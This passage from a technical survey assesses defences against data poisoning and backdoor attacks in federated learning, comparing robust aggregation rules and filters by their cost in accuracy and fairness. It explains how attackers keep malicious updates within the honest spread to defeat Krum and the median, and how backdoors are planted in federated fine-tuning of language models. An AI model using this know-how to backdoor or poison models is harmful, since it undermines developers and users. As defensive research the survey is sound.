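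With a suitable limit in place, an attacker who controlled the update did little better than one who trained on poisoned data. The limit therefore removes most of the extra danger that federated learning creates. It does not stop ordinary data poisoning, which a developer with a central dataset could at least try to counter with a filter.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found, in a test with 1,000 clients per round, that limits and noise strong enough to stop the attack also made the word predictor much less accurate. At milder settings, the backdoor still worked for some sentences when 5% of the clients in a round were malicious. Lycklama and colleagues report hardly any loss of accuracy with well-chosen limits, but they tested smaller tasks.

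### Can anyone find the backdoor afterwards?

Wang and colleagues offer three theoretical arguments that, once malicious updates get through, it is difficult to find the backdoor in the finished model.

The first connects backdoors with adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that make a model give a wrong answer. Suppose changes of size ε are enough to fool a network on each of k rare inputs. Wang and colleagues prove that changing the weights of one layer can then produce the same errors on the unchanged inputs, while every ordinary training sample gets the same answer as before. The change needed is at most

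ε × √k / ρ

where ρ measures how distinct the samples are from one another in the network's internal representation. Since nobody knows how to build large models without adversarial examples, nobody should expect to build them without room for backdoors.

However, the theorem applies only if the representations in that layer are linearly independent, which requires at least as many units in the layer as there are samples. With 50,000 training images, the layer would need at least 50,000 units. The theorem also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that a client could reach them through small updates while honest clients' updates counteract its own.

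The second result is that it is NP-hard to check whether a network agrees with the correct labelling rule on every possible input, so no known method solves all cases in a reasonable time. The result does not show that typical cases are hard, and a defender who finds one triggered input has found the backdoor without solving the general problem.

The third argument, which is closer to practice, is that two networks can differ only in a tiny region of the possible inputs. For example, they might differ only where an input's 1,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1, average more than 0.75. Random inputs average close to 0.5, so random tests would practically never reveal the difference. If both networks are also flat outside the region, a search that follows the gradient has no direction to follow. Wang and colleagues prove that such pairs exist, but a backdoor from real training may leave more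 traces.

### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that most experiments assume too many malicious clients. Studies of indiscriminate attacks commonly assumed that the attacker controls up to 25% of the clients, and studies of defences assumed up to 50%. Gboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. They estimate from surveys and discussions among specialists that an attacker who only poisons data could realistically control at most 0.1% of clients, and one who has to break into devices and alter their updates at most 0.01%.

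They then simulated systems with 1,000 to 34,000 clients, selecting 25 to 50 per round. With plain averaging and no defence, accuracy was:

| Dataset | No attack | Poisoned data, 0.1% of clients | Poisoned updates, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (handwriting) | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Plain averaging lost ten percentage points of accuracy when one client in 10,000 was malicious, so Shejwalkar and colleagues are generous in calling it highly robust. With a size limit or another robust rule, attacks reduced accuracy by less than one point in most settings, even when 1% of the clients were malicious. Capping how much data each client may contribute also worked well against poisoned data.

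These experiments included no backdoor attacks, so they do not settle the dispute about them, but the estimate of scale is relevant. With 0.01% malicious clients and 50 clients per round, the attacker appears about once in 200 rounds. Wang and colleagues mostly assumed one appearance in ten rounds, and their fixed pools of attackers made up 0.5–5% of all clients. They report that rarer appearances slow the attack but do not prevent it if training runs long enough, though the lowest frequency they tried was once in 100 rounds.

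The objection also doesn't rule out the original attack, which used eight malicious clients among 80,000. That is 0.01%, the share that Shejwalkar and colleagues accept as realistic. The size limit stops this attack, and an operator who relied only on malicious clients being few would remain exposed to it.

A percentage can also mislead, because the attacker pays per device. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the price of a phone at about $25. At that price, 0.01% of a billion phones would cost $2.5 million, not counting the much larger expense of running them undetected. The same share of an app with 80,000 users is eight phones, which would cost $200. The argument from cost is therefore convincing for Gboard but weak for a small system, unless something else keeps attackers out.

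They also assume that the operator can prevent one person from registering thousands of fake clients, and that an attacker with real control over many phones would find bank fraud more profitable. Both assumptions are plausible, but neither is based on measurements of attacks on working systems. Two of the four authors and most of the team behind the 2019 paper worked at Google, which operates Gboard. They know production systems well, but their employer has an interest in the conclusion.

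### Proving the size of a hidden update

Size limits and secure aggregation seem incompatible, since the server would have to measure updates it cannot see. It cannot leave the measuring to the clients either, because a malicious client would ignore the limit. Lycklama and colleagues' system, RoFL, solves this with zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else:

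1. The client sends a commitment to each number in its update. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, in that the server cannot read the number and the client can no longer change it.
2. The client adds a proof that the numbers in the envelopes respect the limit.
3. The server checks the proof and discards the update if it fails.
4. The server combines the remaining updates and learns only their sum.

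To limit the overall length, the client has to prove that the squares of all its numbers add up to less than M². This alone would not be safe, because the cryptography uses arithmetic that wraps around, just as 7 + 6 gives 1 on a twelve-hour clock. A malicious client could therefore choose huge numbers whose squares appear to add up to very little. To prevent this, the client also proves that each number is small.

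A simpler rule limits each number in an update separately, and the server can save time by checking only a random sample of them. It chooses the sample after the client has committed to the update and can no longer change it. If 1% of the numbers exceed the limit, a check of 1,000 misses the violation with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. If only one number in 100,000 exceeds it, the same check misses it 99% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack through so few numbers very hard to construct.

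*EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021) allows a wider range of checks. The operator publishes a rule for valid updates, which can be any test of a single update that can be written as a series of additions and multiplications. Each client splits its update into shares and distributes them among the other clients, who together verify a proof that the update follows the rule, under the server's supervision. No small group of clients can reconstruct the update. The system removes invalid updates and continues, so a malicious client cannot halt training by sending one. In a test with 100 clients, 10% of them malicious, a digit classifier became as accurate as one trained without an attack.

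Both systems verify that an update obeys the rule, not that it came from honest data. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues make this explicit in their description of what the server receives:

result = sum of all honest updates + sum of the malicious updates that pass the check

They assume that honest clients always pass. A sustained backdoor on rare inputs can pass too, because its updates need not be unusually large.

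Later work has extended the method. *Armadillo* (2025) combines proofs of an update's size with a different encryption scheme, still with a single server. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit to an update scaled to a standard length, along with its original length, and prove that both are in range. Size proofs don't stop an attacker from submitting 50 small updates under different names, which can have as much effect as one large update. To address this, the paper suggests signatures that reveal when a client has submitted twice, without revealing who the client is. These signatures help only if the operator first verifies that each registered client is a separate person or device.

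### A few hospitals instead of a million phones

Federated learning also connects small groups of organisations, such as hospitals or banks. Shejwalkar and colleagues put the usual number at up to 100 and assume that all of them take part in every round. This changes the argument about small weights:

| | Phones | Ten hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of one client in a round | 1% or less | About 10% |
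| How often one client takes part | Rarely or never | Every round |
| Does the operator know the participants? | Usually not | Yes |

A single malicious or hacked hospital would be able to try to influence the model in every round, the situation Lycklama and colleagues found most dangerous. In their tests, one client in 30 or 40 was enough to plant a backdoor on rare inputs despite the limit on update size. A hospital may also be the only member with patients who have a certain disease, leaving no other member with data to correct the model.

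Shejwalkar and colleagues nevertheless found data poisoning completely ineffective in a simulation with 50 organisations, even with plain averaging. Again, they tested only indiscriminate attacks, and one member in 50 has much less influence than one in ten. They consider model poisoning unlikely in this setting because contracts bind the members and professionals maintain their software. These are good reasons, but they concern the institutions and would apply equally if the members pooled their data.

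Small groups have become more relevant as researchers apply federated learning to large language models. Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When the Aggregator Cheats*, describe systems that answer medical, legal and mental-health questions as a growing use. One of their experiments fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on medical questions held by just four clients, each of which would have a quarter of the weight in an equal average. (The paper is about a different threat, a dishonest server that plants the backdoor itself.)

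Unlike phone owners, organisations can examine their own data before training. Shejwalkar and colleagues expect them to do so, for instance by removing suspiciously large batches. A hospital could also run the outlier filters described earlier on its own records without showing the records to anyone. These checks protect the group against poisoned data that an honest member has received from elsewhere, but not against a member that poisons its own data.

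## Which rules for combining client updates resist malicious clients, and when do they fail?

Plain averaging lets a single client shift the shared model by any amount. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that a minority of malicious clients should not be able to control, though such rules can still be exploited.

Suppose four honest clients send updates that raise the parameter by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a malicious client sends one that raises it by 50. The mean is 10.84, about ten times the honest average of 1.05. The median is 1.1. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest values and averages the rest, also gives 1.1, so both rules almost cancel the attack.

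If the malicious client instead sends 0.9, the median and the trimmed mean both fall to 1.0. The value doesn't look suspicious because an honest client sent the same number. The plain mean would have been 1.02, which is closer to the honest average. Robust rules limit the effect of extreme values, but they can give a moderate false value more influence than averaging does.

An error of 0.05 matters because the attacker can repeat it in every round. Late in training, the honest updates to a parameter should roughly cancel out. Suppose they are −0.15, −0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. If the malicious client sends −0.15, the median is −0.05, so the parameter moves even though the honest updates average zero. Over 100 rounds the drift could reach 5 unless the honest clients' updates counteract it, just as with small malicious updates under a size limit. The attacker can do this to all of a real model's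 millions of parameters at once.

### Four rules and their proofs

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each parameter separately. The trimmed mean also treats each parameter separately, and drops at least as many values at each end as there are malicious clients.

Krum instead picks one client's whole update. With m clients, of which the server assumes that c are malicious, it gives each update a score:

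score of an update = sum of its squared distances to the m − c − 2 updates closest to it

The update with the lowest score becomes the result. In the example, Krum counts the two nearest neighbours of each value. If the malicious client sends 50, Krum picks 1.0 or 1.1, which tie. If it sends 0.9, the two clients with that value support each other, and Krum picks 0.9:

| Malicious client sends | Mean | Median | Trimmed mean | Krum |
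|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10.84 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.0 or 1.1 |
| 0.9 | 1.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

Krum can also select an update that is close to the others overall but has an extreme value in one parameter. Bulyan was designed to prevent this. It first runs Krum repeatedly to select up to m − 2c updates. Then, for each parameter, it averages the selected values closest to their median, leaving out at least 2c values. With seven clients, one of them malicious, it selects five updates and averages three values per parameter.

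Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, set out what the proofs for these rules require:

| Rule | Limit on malicious clients | Limit with 100 clients | What the proof assumes about the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | c < m/2 | 49 | Strongly convex |
| Trimmed mean | c < m/2 | 49 | Strongly convex |
| Krum | c < (m − 2)/2 | 48 | Certain functions only |
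| Bulyan | c ≤ (m − 3)/4 | 24 | Certain conditions |

A strongly convex loss is bowl-shaped, which again rules out neural networks. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) add in *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that all four rules assume every client has the same amount and kind of data.

Even where the assumptions hold, the proofs promise less than the limits suggest. If each client has s samples, the error of the trimmed mean is at most proportional to

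c / (m√s) + 1 / √(ms)

Ignoring logarithms, with 20 malicious clients out of 100 and 600 samples each, the first term is about 0.008 and the second about 0.004. If a fifth of the clients are still malicious, recruiting more of them shrinks the second term but not the first. The formula leaves out a constant factor, which could be 1 or 100, so it can be used to estimate how the error changes with the amount of data, but not whether the model will be any good.

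### Lies within the honest spread

*A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) describes an attack that exploits the weakness shown in the one-number example. Earlier work had assumed that a harmful update must differ greatly from the honest ones. The attacker uses its own clients' updates to estimate how much honest updates vary, then shifts every parameter by an amount within that variation.

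An attacker can set the median without controlling a majority of clients if a few honest clients send unusual values. For example, if 24 of 50 clients are malicious and all send the same value, the median equals that value when two honest clients send values beyond it.

Krum is even easier to mislead. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are malicious, and honest updates vary independently with standard deviation σ in each of d parameters. The malicious clients all send the same update, which differs from the honest average by σ in every parameter. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about 2dσ², and so is the distance between a malicious update and an honest one. Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its 38 nearest neighbours and picks the update with the lowest total. An honest update's total is about 38 × 2dσ² = 76dσ². A malicious update is at distance zero from the nine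 others like it, so its total is only about 29 × 2dσ² = 58dσ², and Krum picks it.

Baruch and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with 51 clients, a fifth of them malicious, and a shift of one standard deviation. The network was small, so accuracy without an attack was only 59.6%. The attack reduced accuracy by a relative 28% under plain averaging, 45% under a variant of the trimmed mean, 52% under Bulyan and 66% under Krum. With only 5% of clients malicious, accuracy under Krum still fell by a third.

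Plain averaging did best because the honest clients' updates diluted the malicious shifts. It is still a poor choice, since a single client with a huge update would defeat it. An attacker who doesn't know which rule the server uses could have one client send a huge update and the rest carry out the subtle attack.

### Why a backdoor can survive

The same method can plant a backdoor. In this test, 12 of the 51 clients were malicious, and the trigger was a bright square in the corner of the image. The attacker kept each parameter within a fifth of a standard deviation of the average. The results on CIFAR-10 were:

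| Rule | Accuracy on ordinary images | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

Accuracy fell by four to eight percentage points under the robust rules, a drop that a developer might not notice in a new task with no known standard. On handwritten digits, the backdoor worked almost every time under all three, and accuracy fell by less than one point. With larger shifts, the digit backdoor also succeeded 100% of the time against plain averaging.

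These results do not contradict the proofs, which concern the average loss on the honest clients' data:

average loss = (loss on client 1's data + … + loss on client h's data) / h

If no honest client has an image with the trigger, a model with the backdoor can have the same average loss as one without it. A rule can therefore bring the model as close to the lowest average loss as it has been proven to and still leave the backdoor in place. The same problem arises with any rare input, because errors on it may change the average loss very little.

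### Attacks fitted to the rule

Fang and colleagues tested how much damage an attacker could do by designing malicious updates for a particular combining rule. In each round, their attacker estimates which way every parameter would move without an attack, then chooses updates that push the combined result as far as possible in the opposite direction. They ran each experiment 50 times with 100 clients, 20 of them malicious.

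The table gives the test error on handwritten digits for logistic regression, a simple classifier that the theory covers. In the third column, the malicious clients followed the training procedure but used data with false labels. In the last two columns, they chose their updates directly.

| Rule | No attack | False labels | Fitted attack, attacker sees only its own clients | Fitted attack, attacker sees all clients |
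|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 13% | 72% | 80% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 13% | 23% | 52% |
| Median | 13% | 15% | 19% | 29% |

All three rules worked well against the false labels. They were weaker against clients that controlled their own updates. The median resisted these clients best, but it did much worse with a neural network that classified images of tissue from cancer patients. With that network, an attacker that saw only its own clients raised the error from 17% to 57% under the median and to 69% under the trimmed mean.

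Keeping the combining rule secret from attackers helps a little. An attack designed for the trimmed mean had no effect on Krum, but it raised the error under the median from 13% to 20%. Watching the training error did not reveal the attack, because the error kept falling as usual.

In their tests on digits, the attacks became effective when roughly 10–15% of the participating clients were malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider the realistic share far lower for a phone keyboard with a billion users. But two dishonest members in a group of ten hospitals would make up 20%, which is above that range.

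Fang and colleagues also tried two defences of their own. In both, the server uses a small validation set to check how each update affects the model, and drops the most harmful updates before combining the rest. One defence checks the model's error and the other checks its loss. Checking the loss worked better, and stopped attacks designed for the trimmed mean but not those designed for Krum.

### Rules that use more information

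The validation set brings in something that the malicious clients cannot change. FLTrust makes fuller use of this idea, as Zhang and colleagues describe. The server has a small, clean dataset of its own and computes its own update from it in each round. It then compares the direction of each client's update with its own:

trust score = max(0, cosine of the angle between the two updates)

A client's update scores 1 if it points in the same direction as the server's own update, and 0 if it is at a right angle or points the opposite way. The server rescales all client updates to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by their scores. Rescaling prevents a client from gaining influence by sending a very large update. FLTrust does not need most clients to be honest, because it scores them against an update computed from the server's own data.

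However, an update can point mostly in the right direction and still do harm. If an update combines a useful part with an equally large harmful part at a right angle to it, the update is 45 degrees from the useful direction and gets a trust score of 0.71. An honest client with unusual data may well score lower. The server also needs clean data that resemble the clients' data, which it may not have.

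FoolsGold reduces the weight of clients whose updates are too similar. It assumes that honest clients send different updates because their data differ, while an attacker's many fake clients send similar ones because they share a goal. The server adds up each client's updates over the rounds and compares the parts that most directly affect the model's predictions. Krum does the opposite and favours an update with close neighbours. In the one-number example, FoolsGold would treat both clients that sent 0.9 as suspect, including the honest one. It cannot detect a malicious client acting alone, and it may reduce the weight of honest clients whose data happen to be alike.

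FLAME combines three defences against backdoors:

1. Group the updates by direction and keep the large group that points roughly the same way.
2. Shorten any update in it that is longer than the median length.
3. Average the updates and add random noise to the model, in proportion to that median length.

The size limit and the noise should weaken any malicious updates that get past the grouping. The grouping depends on most clients being honest and sending updates that point in similar directions. Honest clients' updates may point in different directions when the clients hold different kinds of data.

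### When honest clients disagree

Most of these rules work less well when clients' data differ, because honest clients then look like outliers too. In most of Fang and colleagues' experiments, error increased as clients' data became more different, even without an attack. They suggest that more varied updates leave more room for malicious ones.

No rule can always tell a malicious client from an honest one with unusual data by looking at their updates alone. Suppose nine hospitals send 0 for some parameter and the tenth sends 10. The right answer is 0 if the tenth hospital is malicious, but 1, the average of all ten, if it is honest and has unusual patients. The server receives the same ten numbers either way, so any rule must give the same result, which will be wrong by at least 0.5 in one of the two cases.

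The argument works for any share δ of clients that might be malicious. Let those clients send x and the others 0. The two possible right answers are 0 and δx, so the error is at least δx/2 in one of the two cases. If all the clients are honest, the variance of their updates is ζ² = δ(1 − δ)x². Substituting for x gives

squared error ≥ δζ² / (4(1 − δ))

In the hospital example, δ is 0.1 and ζ² is 9, so the squared error is at least 0.25, which means the error is at least 0.5. This minimum is zero if all honest clients send the same update, and it rises with the differences between their updates and with the share of clients that might be malicious. Removing it takes outside information, such as a trusted dataset or an inspection of the tenth hospital's records, rather than longer training.

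Many rules do much worse than this limit on heterogeneous data. Bucketing, which Sai Praneeth Karimireddy and colleagues published in 2022, is meant to bring them closer to it. The server shuffles the updates, divides them into small groups, averages each group, and applies a rule such as Krum to the averages. An average of two independent updates has half the variance of a single one, so the averages of honest groups differ less than the updates of individual honest clients.

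However, one malicious client corrupts its whole group. With 50 clients, 10 of them malicious, and groups of two, up to 10 of the 25 groups can contain a malicious client, so the share the combining rule must tolerate can double from 20% to 40%. With groups of three, up to 10 of about 17 groups could be corrupted, and no rule that needs an honest majority would be reliable.

### An independent comparison

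Developers of a defence usually choose the attacks they test it on. Zhang and colleagues, who did not develop the rules discussed here, tested 17 defences against 15 attacks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10. They used two versions of federated learning, once with the same mix of classes for every client and once with different mixes.

The first two columns of figures give average accuracy on digits when clients take one training step per round and attackers manipulate updates, mostly to ruin the model. Without an attack, accuracy averaged 97% with even data and 94% with uneven data. The last column gives the average success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10, mostly backdoors, across all four settings.

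| Rule | Accuracy, even data | Accuracy, uneven data | Success of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 71% | 47% | 58% |
| Median | 92% | 52% | 55% |
| Trimmed mean | 73% | 40% | 62% |
| Krum | 70% | 46% | 9% |
| Bulyan | 70% | 45% | 11% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 52% | 26% | 63% |
| FLTrust | 95% | 88% | 46% |
| FoolsGold | 85% | 81% | No result |
| FLAME | 94% | 55% | 18% |

Uneven data lowered every rule's accuracy. The median lost 40 percentage points, FLAME 39, FLTrust seven and FoolsGold four. FoolsGold's small loss fits its assumption that honest clients differ from one another, but the result did not hold in the second version of federated learning. There, its accuracy on uneven digit data was 42%, and on CIFAR-10 it stopped with errors because its settings did not suit the data.

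No rule in the table does well against every kind of attack. FLTrust was best against manipulated updates but let almost half of the targeted attacks succeed, while Krum was weak against manipulated updates and best against targeted attacks. This last result seems to contradict Baruch and colleagues, whose backdoor succeeded 95% of the time under Krum. The results probably differ because they designed their updates to stay close to the honest ones, whereas the benchmark's targeted attacks include simple ones that train on poisoned images without disguising the resulting updates. Some of the benchmark's targeted attacks also failed on CIFAR-10 under almost any rule, which lowers the average success rates for all the rules. Krum's 9% is therefore a poor guide to how it would fare against an adaptive attack.

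Bucketing did worse than both plain averaging and Krum without bucketing. This doesn't refute the theory behind bucketing, because with 50 clients and groups of two, Krum's guarantee covers at most 11 malicious clients, and the defence would be expected to fail in a test with more. But operators rarely know how many clients are malicious, so a rule that can make matters worse when they guess wrong is risky.

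In a further test on digits, Zhang and colleagues increased the malicious share from 10% to 48% of 50 clients. Under attacks on the updates, accuracy fell by about 35% with Krum, 20% with FLAME and 1% with FLTrust. They conclude that almost no robust defence exists for heterogeneous data. Their figures support this for backdoors, but FLTrust's results show that it is slightly too strong for indiscriminate attacks, provided the server has suitable clean data.

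### Fine-tuning language models: too much agreement

All the experiments so far used small classifiers. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on the federated fine-tuning of three language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Ten clients took part in every round. In the main tests, up to four were malicious. These clients poisoned half their data and enlarged their updates by a fifth.

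They observed that the malicious updates were very similar to one another, since they served the same goal, while honest updates were more scattered. A rule that trusts the tightest group would then trust the attackers. FedGraph works in three steps:

1. Link two clients if the cosine similarity of their updates is above 0.8.
2. Describe each client by its position in the resulting network: how many links it has, how often it lies on the shortest path between others, and how close it is to the rest.
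3. Group clients with similar descriptions, keep the group that contains a majority, and ignore the updates of the others.

The second step lets FedGraph identify honest clients even when their updates have little in common. In one example, the four malicious clients were all linked to one another and the six honest clients had no links, so the honest clients had identical descriptions and formed the majority group.

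In tests of five backdoor attacks that made Llama 2 insult the user, FedGraph caught an average of 95.5% of the malicious updates and rejected 2.3% of the honest ones. FLAME caught 19% and rejected about half of the honest ones. The paper reports FLAME's average recall as 15.94%, but its five individual results average 19%. FLAME had done far better in the independent benchmark. Part of the difference may come from the scattered honest updates, but FLAME was also a competitor to Chen and colleagues' own method, FedGraph.

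The paper's abstract claims that FedGraph consistently reduces attack success to below 10%. The full results are less uniform:

| What the attacker wanted | Attack success with the trigger, FedGraph |
|---|---|
| Insulting answers | 0–4% |
| Refusing ordinary requests | 0–18% |
| Answering harmful requests | 0–21% |
| Misjudging the sentiment of a text | 29–50% |

The last row overstates the trigger's effect. The same models misjudged 30–50% of the texts without the trigger, so the trigger itself added little. With so many errors on a two-way choice, the models had not learned the task well. The fine-tuned models also had high perplexity (353 for FedGraph's model and more than 250,000 for the model without a defence), which suggests that they were in poor condition. It is unclear how far these results apply to models that work properly.

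FedGraph depends on there being more than one malicious client. With one, it caught 30–40% of the malicious updates, probably because a malicious client with no links to others looks like any scattered honest client. Most of the attacks failed with one malicious client even without a defence. With three, FedGraph caught only 17% of the malicious updates in an attack called Sleeper, and the backdoor worked about as often as under plain averaging (34% compared with 31%).

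The only adaptive attackers the team tested used fewer clients or less poison. The team did not test the more obvious response, in which malicious clients make their updates less alike.

### Poison without malicious clients

Rules for detecting malicious clients assume that the other clients have clean data. Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) dropped this assumption in *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*. In their experiments, every client follows the protocol, but some have unknowingly trained on poisoned examples, for instance from a public collection of conversations.

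One study fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models on two sets of factual questions, divided evenly among ten clients. With 10% of the examples poisoned, the backdoor succeeded 93–99.5% of the time. As a trigger, the ordinary word "Firstly" worked as well as strings of meaningless letters. When the poisoned examples were spread evenly across all clients, 2% was enough for a success rate above 70%.

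Zhao and colleagues explain this by treating the backdoor as a signal. Suppose a share ρ of the clients has poisoned data, and each of their updates contains the same small component b in the direction of the backdoor. The average then contains ρ × b. Averaging over n clients shrinks the random differences between their updates to about 1/√n of their original size, but the shared component does not cancel. The backdoor can therefore be clearer in the combined update than in any single one.

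They measured the signal by splitting each combined update into a part along the estimated backdoor direction and a remainder, then dividing the squared length of the first by that of the second. The ratio rose quickly at the start of training, peaked and then declined. The decline matches the shrinking gradients that Hong and colleagues observed as a network learned its trigger, so a server that begins checking late in training may find nothing.

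In the paper's tests, Krum and FreqFed (which groups updates by their broad patterns) kept attack success close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients had poisoned data, though they reduced accuracy by 1–2%. A third defence, FoundationFL, did not keep attack success close to zero under the same condition. All three failed once most clients had poisoned data. These results are more favourable than the paper's abstract, which calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat.

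FreqFed's success is hard to reconcile with the FedGraph paper, where FreqFed caught only 23% of malicious updates when four of the ten clients were malicious. Both teams used ten clients and models of similar size. But Zhao and colleagues gave all clients the same kind of data, which makes honest updates easier to group. Chen and colleagues gave clients texts of different lengths and let the malicious ones enlarge their updates.

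These rules can fail when more than half of the clients are poisoned, because the poisoned updates are then the majority. If three of the five clients in the one-number example have the same poisoned component in their updates, the median can contain it too, and no client is an outlier. A poisoned public dataset, if widely used, could affect every participant at once. Zhao and colleagues suggest that clients filter their own data better.

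## What do the defences cost in accuracy, fairness, privacy and computing?

Every defence affects some clean samples or honest clients. This often lowers accuracy, and tends to lower it more for small groups. For example, if clients filtered their own data more strictly, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, they would also discard more clean data. Some defences also conflict with privacy or need far more computing.

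### Where to set a filter's threshold

A lower threshold removes more poison and more clean data. Suppose the scores of clean documents follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the scores of poisoned documents follow the same curve shifted up by 3. In a million documents, 250 of them poisoned, the filter would then do the following:

| Remove scores above | Recall | False-positive rate | Poisoned documents left | Clean documents lost |
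|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.7% | 15.9% | 6 | 159,000 |
| 2 | 84.1% | 2.3% | 40 | 23,000 |
| 3 | 50.0% | 0.13% | 125 | 1,350 |

If the attack fails with 100 documents, as it did in the pretraining experiments of Souly and colleagues, a threshold of 2 is low enough, and lowering it to 1 needlessly removes another 136,000 clean documents. If 20 documents are enough for the attack, only the threshold of 1 stops it. In practice, a developer can count the documents removed at each threshold but not the poisoned documents that remain.

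Li and colleagues measured both sides of this trade-off for TraceGuard, their filter for captioned images. They compared it with a version that always removes 5% of the data, and trained one model for each combination:

| Attack | Attack success, no filter | Fixed 5% | TraceGuard | Accuracy, no filter | Fixed 5% | TraceGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP++ | 91.4% | 84.6% | 3.2% | 98.2% | 99.6% | 95.8% |
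| MP-Nav | 94.3% | 74.3% | 0.7% | 88.3% | 86.0% | 74.2% |
| PoisonedEncoder | 100% | 100% | 0% | 61.4% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| Text-Guided Backdoor | 31.1% | 58.9% | 0.9% | 43.1% | 51.7% | 50.7% |

The fixed cut stopped none of these four attacks. TraceGuard stopped all of them, but it lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points against MP-Nav. Better selection would not have avoided this loss, because removing the same number of samples with full knowledge of which were poisoned lowered accuracy by 17 points.

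Even a filter that removes all the poison and nothing else can reduce accuracy. For BadCLIP++, such filtering reduced the model's accuracy to 94.1%, probably because it had also learned something useful from the poisoned pairs.

A fixed cut also removes too little when much of the data is poisoned. If 20% is poisoned, removing 5% leaves at least three-quarters of the poison. In a test at that rate, the BadCLIP++ attack still succeeded 97.6% of the time after the fixed cut, compared with 4.0% after TraceGuard's adaptive cut.

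### Accuracy lost to noise and smaller training sets

Robust training keeps all or most of the data but learns less from it. In one of Li and colleagues' comparisons, RoCLIP, which re-pairs images and captions during training, weakened an attack by 21 points, about as much as TraceGuard (20 points). But RoCLIP reduced ordinary performance by 59 points, compared with half a point for TraceGuard.

How much accuracy a model loses from clipping gradients and adding noise depends heavily on the task. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports a loss of about 2% on handwritten digits and photographs of faces, and almost none on two tabular datasets. In the longer CIFAR-10 runs by Yang and colleagues, the same technique lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points. The noise in each training step has a set size, so it does most damage where the useful signal is weak. Larger batches help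 because the developer adds the noise once per batch, and averaging over more samples shrinks it relative to the signal.

Certified voting reduces accuracy by giving each model less data, which on CIFAR-10 cost more than 20 percentage points even with only 50 models.

### Whose data do the defences discard?

Rare dialects, rare diseases and small groups of users are statistical outliers too. A filter can remove most of their data and still have a low overall false-positive rate. Suppose a dialect makes up 1% of a collection and the filter removes all of it, along with 4% of everything else. The false-positive rate is then about 5%, close to TraceGuard's average. Li and colleagues acknowledge that unequal removal could change the make-up of a collection, but their main results give one rate per attack, so readers can't tell from them whose data the filter removed.

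In federated learning, a robust rule can exclude an honest hospital with unusual patients because its updates differ from the rest. Limiting the size of updates is less severe, but it also affects some clients more than others. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a word predictor on posts by 80,000 Reddit users, with a size limit and a little noise. Its overall accuracy was over 18%, about the same as the 18.3% of a model trained without the limit or noise. But it was less accurate for users with vocabularies of 500 to 1,000 words, and its own vocabulary was smaller.

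The proposed explanation is that simple texts produce small, similar updates, while varied texts produce large ones that the server scales down. The evidence does not fully fit this explanation, because users with the largest vocabularies lost almost no accuracy.

### Uneven losses under private training

The effect is clearer in their experiment on handwritten digits. They cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500 and did not change the other digits. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With clipping and noise, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s but only to 98% on 2s.

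A batch of 256 images contained only two or three 8s, so the model had few gradients from which to learn that digit. Early in ordinary training, the average gradient for 8s was 12 units long, compared with less than 3 for the common digits, so clipping every gradient to a length of 1 shortened those of the 8s most. Clipping alone reduced accuracy on 8s to 93%, so most of the damage appeared only when Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov also added noise.

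They found a similar pattern in a classifier trained on 60,000 tweets in standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English. Private training hardly changed accuracy on the first group but greatly reduced it on the second. To make the task learnable, they added a telltale emoji to most tweets, so the result is little guide to the size of the gap in a real system.

Later work confirms that the gap can be large but does not always appear. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports one case in which accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on well-represented classes and 68 on an underrepresented one. On two datasets about people, Adult and Dutch, the minority group did not always lose more accuracy, so group size is evidently not the only cause. Two other causes, according to the theoretical analysis *Differential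 Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), are clipping and differences in how strongly each group's features stand out.

Part of the gap may come from poor settings. According to *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025), earlier studies reused settings that suited ordinary training. De Oliveira and colleagues (2023) tuned the settings separately for private training and found that the uneven loss was not inevitable. But tuning takes many training runs, and each run on the private data weakens the privacy guarantee.

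### Can a defence treat rare groups better?

A common remedy for imbalanced data is to show the model rare examples more often or give them more weight. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that this can't simply be added to private training, because it breaks the limit on each sample's influence. *SoK: Taming the Triangle* (2023), a review of fairness, interpretability and privacy, describes a version of private training that uses different clipping limits for different groups. But a higher limit for a rare group would also help an attacker who can disguise poisoned samples as data from that group.

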